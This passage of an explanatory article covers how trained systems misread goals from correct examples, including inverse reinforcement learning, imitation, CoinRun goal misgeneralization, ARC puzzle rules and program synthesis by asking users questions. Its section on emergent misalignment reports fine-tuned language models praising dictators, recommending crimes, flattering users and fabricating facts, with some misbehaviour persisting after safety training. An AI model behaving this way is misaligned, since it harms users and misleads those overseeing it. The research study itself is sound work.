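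Milli and Dragan suggested helping people to teach instead of designing robots on the assumption that people teach well, and recent experiments support this. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) guided novices in teaching a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The robot's learning improved by 89% on that movement and by 70% on others the novices hadn't practised.

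*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) shows that even successful demonstrations can teach a robot badly. In simulation, every demonstration completed the task, but differences between them in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Varied examples of numbers or aliens show the learner what doesn't matter, but a robot that copies movements from a few demonstrations may need the person to do the task the same way each time.

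The researchers then trained novices with visual guidance in augmented reality, in a controlled study with 20 people. After the guidance was removed, robots that learned from trained people had success rates 63 percentage points higher on moving blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task than robots that learned from untrained people. Two months later, without further practice, the trained group still led by 24 points on a new task with obstacles and 39 on handling unfamiliar fruit. The study is small, but the effects are large, and the robots didn't need to infer whether anyone was teaching them.

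## How do trained models learn the wrong lesson from correct examples?

An engineer can print out the programs that Flash Fill is choosing between and see that one takes all the capitals while another takes the first letter of each word. Training a neural network produces no such list. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples, and the weights together make up whatever rule the network has learned. Nobody can read that rule directly, so researchers mostly infer it from what the network does, and they may discover that it is wrong only when conditions change.

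### Two routes to the same shop

Researchers often write a goal as a reward function, which assigns points to each move. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with an expert's moves and infers the reward function the expert seems to be following. This is appealing because the expert's goal should still apply in a new place, where copying their moves might not work.

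An expert's behaviour doesn't determine the goal behind it, because many reward functions make the same actions optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000. The most extreme gives zero points for everything, which fits any expert's behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

Suppose a courier rides from a depot to a shop. A left turn leads to a bridge and a right turn to a hill road. Either turn takes one minute, the bridge takes three more, and the hill road takes eight more. She always turns left. One explanation is that she loses a point for every minute. Another is that she also gains 10 points for turning left and loses those 10 points on the bridge.

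| Move | Time score | Bonus score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the depot | −1 | 9 |
| Ride over the bridge | −3 | −13 |
| Turn right at the depot | −1 | −1 |
| Ride over the hill | −8 | −8 |

Both scores give −4 for the bridge route and −9 for the hill route. Software could record her routes for a year, including the occasional day when she took the hill, and still have no evidence for one score over the other.

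Then roadworks change the junction so that the left turn leads to the hill and the right turn to the bridge. Under the time score, turning right is now better, at −4 against −9. Under the bonus score, turning left is better, at 9 − 8 = 1 against −1 − 13 = −14. A robot that had learned the bonus score would turn left and take nine minutes instead of four.

The bonus is an example of what researchers call potential shaping. Pick any number Φ for each place, and change the reward for a move from place s to place s′ like this:

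new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is how much a point is worth if it comes one move later. In the courier's case γ is 1, and Φ is 10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which behaviour is best. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes from this that software which sees only the best behaviour can't choose among shaped versions of a reward, and that some of these versions fail when moves start to lead somewhere else. The bonus score fails because it gives the 10 points for the left turn. If it gave them for reaching the bridge, they would still cancel out after the roadworks.

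According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert's behaviour on a single map determines the reward except for shaping and the points for moves the expert never makes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, nobody can guarantee that the learned reward will work on a different map. Even on the same map, it may not work for a robot that is more or less patient than the expert. Suppose the 10-point bonus had been on the hill route, and the robot values a point half as much if it comes one move later. The robot would score the hill at 9 − 9 = 0 and the bridge at −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so it would take the hill.

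Watching the courier after the roadworks would help, because she'd turn right, which is inconsistent with the bonus score. In theory, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives methods for choosing the environments. But real software finds only an approximate fit. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which a reward makes both experts look nearly optimal and still leads to poor behaviour in a third environment.

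### The light on the dashboard

Many robots learn by copying an expert's actions, without a reward. In behavioural cloning, a network receives what the expert saw at each moment and learns to predict what the expert did.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe how this can go wrong with two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard can drive.

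The network learns to rely on the brake light because the light predicts braking very well. If the driver holds the brake for 50 frames of video at each stop, the light is already on for about 49 of them. The rule "brake when the light is on" gets nearly every braking frame right, and it is much easier to learn than recognizing pedestrians. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking. More recordings of the same driver won't expose the mistake, because the driver was doing the braking in those too.

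The researchers tested this on five control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the network saw. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

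In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of driving software in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which could see the path the car had just taken.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

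Ordinary overfitting, where a network memorizes its training data, doesn't explain this, because the version with the path predicted new recordings better, which means the usual test rewarded the wrong thing. Wang's experiment doesn't prove that the software mistook an effect for a cause, but the pattern matches the Pong test, where the researchers planted the misleading clue themselves.

To repair the networks, de Haan and colleagues trained each one to work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the game. On the two simplest tasks, tens of rounds were enough to find the right inputs. But these rounds supplied the score the imitator gets when it acts for itself, which the demonstrations lacked.

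Later models have the same problem as those small networks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that mostly repeat their own previous action, since experts usually carry on with what they were doing. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving software that learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Apart from having the expert return to correct the imitator as it works, which is expensive, each fix has been specific to one case.

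Some researchers dispute this diagnosis and blame feedback, in which an imitator's small errors lead it into situations the expert never showed. The two explanations overlap, and under either one, adding more recordings is not a reliable fix. In the setup that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses, the network can reproduce part of the answer exactly by copying its own input, however much data it gets.

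### The coin at the end of the level

An imitator has to guess the goal from the expert's actions. A reinforcement learning system receives the reward directly, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it can still learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

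This is called goal misgeneralization: the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. The agent still dodged the enemies in the new levels. A less skilled agent would have died on the way, which would have shown that it couldn't cope with those levels.

Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps and got the same failure, because "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same place in every level. Both strategies therefore earn the reward, and going right is presumably easier to learn than recognizing a small yellow object.

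"Go to the wall" also fits the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned this goal by letting it pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. These agents also have a critic, a component that estimates how many points lie ahead and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and showing it a coin made no detectable difference. A single training run had therefore produced two wrong readings of the goal, with the agent moving right and the critic valuing the wall.

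In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the researchers wanted it to follow colour or shape, which the training didn't show. Its preference for colour came from the network's own bias, which nobody had chosen.

Another agent learned to pursue a means as if it were the goal. It got points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

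A few counterexamples in the training data make a big difference. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coin within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze with cheese in the top right corner as the target, Langosco's agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. How much variation is needed apparently depends on the task, and someone has to notice that the coin is always on the right before they can add any.

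### Right answers from the wrong rule

Unlike a game agent, which can't explain its goal, a language model can write down the rule it is using. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* to check whether models that solve grid puzzles have found the intended rule.

The researchers tested three models from 2025 on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC built around ideas like "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit all the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit.

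The table shows the rules behind the correct grids, for models that could also run Python code. The human figures leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to sort.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
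| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

When the grids were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. In one puzzle, the solver had to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common values, sort them by number and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fit every example but failed on the test grid. The digits were arbitrary codes for the colours, so their order was an incidental feature that people looking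 at coloured squares never saw.

Of the grids that o3 got wrong with text, 52.1% came with a rule that fit every example but wasn't the intended one, or about 61 of the 480 puzzles. These rules described real patterns in the examples, but the patterns didn't hold for the next grid.

With images, the models instead named the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. o3 named the rule 40.0% of the time and drew the right grid 29.2% of the time, while Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models had often understood the puzzle but failed to carry out the rule, so the grid scores understated their ability to find rules.

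A written rule might not be the one the model used, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the grid matched the rule. The comparison with people is less secure, because people might also have used number patterns if they had seen digits instead of colours, and nobody has tested that. To test whether the digits mattered to a newer model, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol such as "&" or "#", which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits.

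By 2026, leading models had nearly mastered the original ARC puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether they could also use each puzzle's rule in other ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, sort correct examples from incorrect ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right grid for 63 to 89% of 400 public puzzles. They passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1 to 8% of 50 new ones.

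Those last figures don't show that the models misread 92% or more of the new puzzles, because passing five tests is harder than passing one, and most of the models ran with low reasoning effort. The errors were also inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program for one of the public puzzles but failed another test on it, its wrong answer matched its own program only 21.1% of the time. Usually the model had found the right rule but didn't follow it consistently. A clearer example would help only when the model had the wrong rule, though a user would see the same bad result in both cases.

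### When a narrow lesson spreads

The puzzle-solving models inferred too much from a few grids. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can produce a much broader wrong generalization.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a broader set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

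As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the code alone can't account for the effect. Insecure code that nobody asked for fits the narrow rule "write code like this", but it also fits "harm the person you're working for". A stated benign purpose makes the second reading much less likely.

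Nadaf repeated the comparison on a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, and the difference didn't show up in its answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of them were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0% after training on the educational version. However, the first step of training did push the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose.

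Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests why a narrow lesson can spread. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The resulting difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared component throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced them in up to 45.4% of cases. Apparently, the model already had a general representation of a reckless speaker, and the narrow examples activated it. But blocking the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment.

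Other traits spread too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned to flatter users or make up facts in one subject did the same when they gave advice on health, careers and car maintenance. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a trait appears inside and outside the training subject, and found that roughly the same curve relates the two across five models.

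Harmless examples can also teach the wrong lesson. In later work on what they called "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a model to give names for birds that had all once been correct but were now outdated, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Nothing in the examples showed whether the lesson was about birds or about the period, just as a tailor's swatch doesn't show that its size is irrelevant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies three more narrow datasets that made models broadly misaligned, including one about German cities.

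A model can also seem to have unlearned the broad lesson when it still applies it to a narrower range of prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% on the standard questions, but the model still occasionally misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

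### Would a larger model know better?

Many of these mistakes look like failures of common sense. Anyone who has played a video game would guess that the coin matters, and would find a 10-point bonus for left turns a strange explanation of the courier's route. A larger model that has learned more about what people usually want should therefore make fewer of these mistakes.

On puzzles, this is partly true. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), the larger model in each family did better. Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of the answers right, and the 9-billion-parameter version got 32.9%. The older Qwen3-32B got only 10.5%, although it is larger than both, so better training mattered even more than size.

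Their tests also show that a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model has learned the right rule. Each of the 1,600 new puzzles had three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open models, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Some of this gap must come from slips in applying the right rule, because even a 10% chance of error on each grid would leave only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The rest probably comes partly from rules that work on only some of the grids.

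More examples helped a very small model more than size helped the large ones. A network with 18 million parameters, trained only on these puzzles, fully solved 2% of them with three examples per puzzle. With 24 examples per puzzle, it fully solved 58.3%, more than any of the large models, which had only three. The comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that much of the difficulty came from three examples leaving too many interpretations open.

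Larger models have so far shown worse emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 would "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but would track the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

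The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, and it rose to 0.90 with medical data instead of code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5-397B.

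One possible reason is that a larger model has learned more about the sort of person who would write harmful code without saying so, and can therefore infer more from the same examples. If so, the knowledge that helps it guess what a user means also gives it more ways to draw unwarranted conclusions from them. Thirteen models are too few to establish this, and the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in other ways, such as how well behaved they were initially.

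Still, a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that they had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it appeared after step 8 of about 40, when one run had learned 93% of the task and the other all of it. The model learned little more about insecure code in the remaining steps, and a developer who measured only the code would have had no reason to suspect that anything else was changing.

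## How can a wrong reading be found before the system acts on it?

The woman with the column of names can't tell which rule the software has chosen by checking "AL" against Ada Lovelace, because every candidate rule gives "AL". A wrong reading shows up only on a name where the candidates disagree. Software that keeps several candidates can look for such a name by running them all on the rows she hasn't filled in, then ask her about a row where the results differ.

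The model in SketchDynamics also generated clarifying questions, but only about ambiguities it had detected in the sketch. Running the candidates can reveal a disagreement that nobody suspected.

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to generate short programs without loops from examples. As Mayer and colleagues describe it, the software generated two programs that both fit the examples, along with a distinguishing input, on which their outputs differed. The correct output for that input rules out at least one of the two programs, and the software can then look for another pair. One application was working out what deliberately scrambled malware does. In that case, a computer can get the correct output by running the scrambled program. A spreadsheet user has to work out each answer herself, so the software should ask her as few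 questions as possible.

### Choosing which name to ask about

Suppose the software is considering the four rules for initials and treats them as equally likely. It can measure the value of a question in bits. One bit is what we learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The general formula is

value = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of answer a, and the sum covers all the answers that the candidates give.

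| Name | Answers from the four rules | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck | MP from all four | 0 bits |
| Alan Turing | AT from three, A and a space from one | 0.81 bits |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | LB from two, LvB from one, Li from one | 1.5 bits |
| Johann Wolfgang von Goethe | JWvG, JWG, JG and Jn from one each | 2 bits |

For Beethoven, the calculation is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5. For Turing, it is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.81.

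Asking about Goethe would identify the rule with one question, but the column may not contain a name like that. The next best choice is Beethoven. If the user types "LvB" or "Li", only one rule is left. If she types "LB", she could want all the capitals or the first letters of the first and last words. The software then asks about Mary Ann Evans, whose name becomes "MAE" under the first rule and "ME" under the second. Starting with Beethoven takes 1.5 questions on average. Starting with Alan Turing takes 2.25, because three times out of four the answer eliminates only one rule.

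The formula measures uncertainty about the answer, although the software has to identify the rule. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works. Each rule gives exactly one answer for each name, so any uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about the rule. Learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the rule by the same amount, on average. The best next question is therefore the one whose answer the software is least able to predict.

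Tiwari and colleagues pick the best question at each step, though this doesn't always produce the shortest series of questions. They prove that finding the shortest series is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, and they choose one question at a time for that reason.

However well a system chooses its questions, it needs a minimum number of them. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) study systems that propose a program, receive a counterexample if it is wrong, and try again. They show that when the set of candidates is finite, the number of counterexamples needed is at least the "teaching dimension", which is the number of examples that a teacher who knew the program would need to single it out in the hardest case. If Goethe isn't in the column, even a teacher who knows that the rule is "all capitals" needs two names to convey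 it.

The software also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Tiwari and colleagues count two kinds of mistakes: asking when the program is already right, and failing to ask when it is wrong. Asking more readily reduces the second kind but increases the first.

A question's value in bits doesn't reflect what is at stake. If the odds are nine to one that the user wants "LB" for Beethoven, the question is worth only 0.47 bits, whether she is labelling luggage or preparing legal documents. A system also has to consider how bad a wrong guess would be, as with the robot and the letters on the table.

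### Asking questions or showing the programs

Software could show the user its candidate programs and let her choose, instead of asking her questions. Users of these tools have often requested this. When Microsoft released a data-extraction feature for PowerShell, its scripting tool, expert users complained that they couldn't see what it had learned. Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program, but at least one expert found the program hard to understand. Mayer and colleagues quote the expert as saying, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

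FlashProg was a tool built to try both approaches on text files. Its program browser described the chosen program in English and offered up to five alternatives for each part. Its question panel replaced parts of the top-ranked program to make ten variants, found the first place where a variant's output differed, and asked the user which output was right. For a bibliography, it might ask whether an author's name was "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user could also choose neither. FlashProg treated each answer as another example and searched again.

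Twenty-nine people used FlashProg to extract data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. Each person had the question panel for one file, the program browser for another, and neither for the third. The researchers had chosen 6 to 13 values in each file that were easy to get wrong, and they counted how many each person missed.

People made fewer errors with the questions than without either aid (p = 0.01). The evidence that the browser reduced errors was weaker (p = 0.06). But the two aids did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that the questions prevent more errors than the browser. Neither aid measurably changed how long people took.

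The tools differed more clearly in how many people used them. Of the 29 people, 27 (93%) used the question panel when it was available, but only 13 (45%) used the browser. Nine of those 13 didn't report trying the alternatives it offered. One said the program was understandable "but it was not clear how to modify" it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that having the browser open may have helped simply because people looked at the screen for longer and noticed more mistakes.

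More than 50 other people quit the study before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks they completed, but the ratings come only from people who finished, and those people were probably more patient or liked the tool more. On average, they rated the usefulness of the questions 5.4 out of 7 and that of the browser 4.2. All but one had some programming experience, so people who had never programmed might have found the browser even less useful.

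People were somewhat more confident in the results for the current file with the questions (p = 0.07), but neither aid made them more willing to trust the program on other files. This seems reasonable, since every question was about the current file.

### When a language model supplies the candidates

FlashProg could consider only programs in the restricted languages its designers had written. Chan and Cotterell use a language model to propose candidates in Python instead. Their system works like this:

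1. The model writes 64 programs from the examples so far. Another model has already made up 64 test inputs.
2. The system runs every program on every test input and groups together the programs that always give the same outputs.
3. It finds the test input whose answer would be most informative and asks for the correct output.
4. It eliminates the programs that gave a different output. If too few are left, the model writes more, this time with the new answer among its examples.

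Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on how many questions it can take before one group has more than half the total weight and the system stops:

number of questions ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

Here p is the initial weight of the group that contains the right program, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula assumes that p is no more than half. The symbol γ is the smallest amount of information that any of the questions is guaranteed to provide. A question provides the least information when the user gives the most likely answer, so its guaranteed information is −log₂ of that answer's probability. The most likely answer for Beethoven, "LB", has a probability of one half, so that question guarantees 1 bit, while the one about Turing guarantees only 0.415 bits.

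With the four rules for initials, p is ¼. If every question guarantees at least 1 bit, the limit is log₂ 2 + 1 = 2 questions, which matches asking about Beethoven and then Evans. Even if the right program starts with a thousandth of the weight, nine such questions are enough. If each question guarantees only a tenth of a bit, the limit rises to 90.

This limit is encouraging because it depends only on how plausible the right program seemed at the start, not on how many programs are possible. But it applies to how long the system can take to stop, and the system may stop on the wrong program.

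Chan and Cotterell tested their six open models on CodeARC, a benchmark of Python functions in which a computer answers every question correctly. They compared their method with the benchmark's own agent, in which the language model picks the questions and stops when it is confident. That agent had an advantage because it could also submit up to two programs along the way to check whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of functions recovered from one starting example.

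| Model | Model picks its own questions | Heaviest group, no questions | Random questions | Most informative questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.0 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 33.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.3 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 17.1 |

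The new method beat the agent for every model except Ministral-8B, which did noticeably worse. The largest gain, 22 percentage points, came when Olmo3-7B started with ten examples instead of one. The method also needed fewer answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, it used 9 examples on average, compared with 19.5 for the agent. But it used more computing, with 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem instead of 5 to 10.

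Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved roughly one question per problem but had little effect on accuracy. Which programs the model proposed and how much weight they had mattered more. In 13 to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the proposed programs fit the answers. In another 34 to 63%, the system settled on a wrong program.

The wrong choices came largely from the models' overconfidence. The system was allowed up to 30 examples, but the runs that returned a program used an average of only 2.3 to 2.7, including the initial one. An overconfident prior therefore favours the wrong program and also ends the questions after one or two, before any of them can expose the error.

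Proposing more programs improved accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs. A leading model would surely propose the right program more often than these six small models, but it is less certain that its weights would be better calibrated.

### Asking about behaviour

All of these systems ask for the correct output on a particular input. Answering is easy when the input is a name but can be tedious when it is a large table or a crowded photograph. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that instead asks multiple-choice questions about what a program should do in general.

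In one example, Alice wants to blur every face except her own in her photo collection. She edits one photo to show what she wants, but in that photo she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left. The software could therefore blur everyone who isn't Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, or everyone who isn't furthest to the left.

An older system might look through her collection for a photo on which these programs disagree, find one of a large party, and have her mark every face that should be blurred. Socrates describes an imaginary photo with three people in it:

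- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not on the far left
- Person X, who is smiling and on the far left but not blonde
- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left

It asks who should stay unblurred, and each of the four programs leads to a different choice:

| Answer | Program it fits |
|---|---|
| Only Alice | Blur everyone who isn't Alice |
| Alice and Person X | Blur everyone who isn't smiling |
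| Alice and Person Y | Blur everyone who isn't blonde |
| None of the above | Blur everyone who isn't on the far left |

To write such a question, Socrates compares the programs in pairs and works out conditions under which their results must differ, such as "Alice is not smiling, but someone else is". It combines these into a short description that separates as many pairs as possible. Then it groups the programs by what they would do in that situation and merges the groups into at most four answers. Socrates does all of this in formal logic, and a language model (GPT-4o) translates the result into English.

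Socrates rates a question by its disambiguation power, the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

disambiguation power = 1 − (number of programs in the largest group ÷ total number of programs)

With only these four programs, the question about the imaginary photo scores 1 − ¼ = ¾, while asking about Beethoven scores ½ and asking about Alan Turing scores ¼. Socrates then subtracts a penalty for complicated wording, because a question is of little use if people can't understand it. The measure counts every program equally, so it does not account for which ones people usually want.

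Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks that involved rearranging tables, restructuring JSON data files, editing photos and finding photos. They repeated each task five times with different starting examples, and simulated users answered every question correctly. Socrates found the right program every time. On the tables and data files, the earlier system SampleSy found it for 77.5% of the tasks, and LearnSy, also an earlier system, for 76.2%. SampleSy did worst on the data files, failing on more than a third of them. On the photo tasks, SmartLabel succeeded 85.5% of the time.

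The earlier systems failed mostly because they drew their questions from a fixed collection of inputs. When the remaining programs agreed on the whole collection, the system picked one at random, and that program sometimes did something the user didn't intend on an input outside the collection. The imaginary cases in Socrates give a user who wants to reuse the program on new inputs a better chance of finding the mistake beforehand.

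The researchers also had 18 computer science students answer questions from Socrates and from the older systems. The table shows how often the students answered correctly.

| Task | Multiple choice | Output for a particular input |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring data files | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Finding photos | 92.3% | 57.8% |
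| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Overall, the students answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately, a gain of 24 percentage points, in about the same time. Accuracy rose in the photo tasks because students often missed or misidentified objects when they had to mark them in a photo, and a written description avoids these errors. The gain was much smaller for tables, where typing out the result was slow but less error-prone.

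### Networks trained to disagree

A neural network trained in the usual way provides only one candidate reading of the goal. Training several networks from different random starting points may not provide more, because they tend to learn the same easy rule. Ten agents trained on the usual CoinRun levels would probably all run to the right, so comparing them would not reveal a wrong reading.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deliberately train for disagreement. In their illustration, the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could learn to recognize the animal or the background, and either rule would get every training photo right. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. It penalizes the heads for three things:

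- wrong answers on the labelled training photos
- answers that are too closely related on a second set of photos, which come from the new setting and have no labels
- giving one answer too often on the second set, such as calling everything a camel

The second penalty pushes the heads to be statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Rewarding opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because if one head labeled a photo "cow" whenever the other labeled it "camel", and vice versa, they would disagree about every photo while relying on the same feature. With independence, one head may learn to recognize animals while the other learns backgrounds.

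DivDis next finds the photos on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and asks a person to label them. A single label can be enough to choose between the two heads. In tests where the accidental feature matched the correct label in all the training data, DivDis used four labels from the new setting and did better than two methods that used 128 to adjust an ordinary network.

In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain and look accurate on this collection, then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis. Detecting the drain and detecting the collapsed lung would give different answers on an X-ray of an untreated patient, so that image could be used to tell the two rules apart. A doctor could also use software that highlights the part of the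 image each head relies on to see whether it is the lung or the drain.

Putting the CoinRun coin in a random place also worked by breaking a correlation that had held throughout training, but the researchers had to think of moving it. DivDis can find the unusual cases without anyone naming the feature first, as long as the unlabelled photos include such cases. If those photos also show only cows on grass and camels on sand, there are no natural cases on which the heads' predictions can differ. And with only two heads, DivDis may separate the animal from the background but miss a third rule, such as one that depends on the camera angle.

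Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image and text classifiers. DivDis would probably be harder to apply to agents that take hundreds of actions, because two agents can take different routes to the same goal, and those differences in route would not help identify the goal each had learned.

### What the questions can miss

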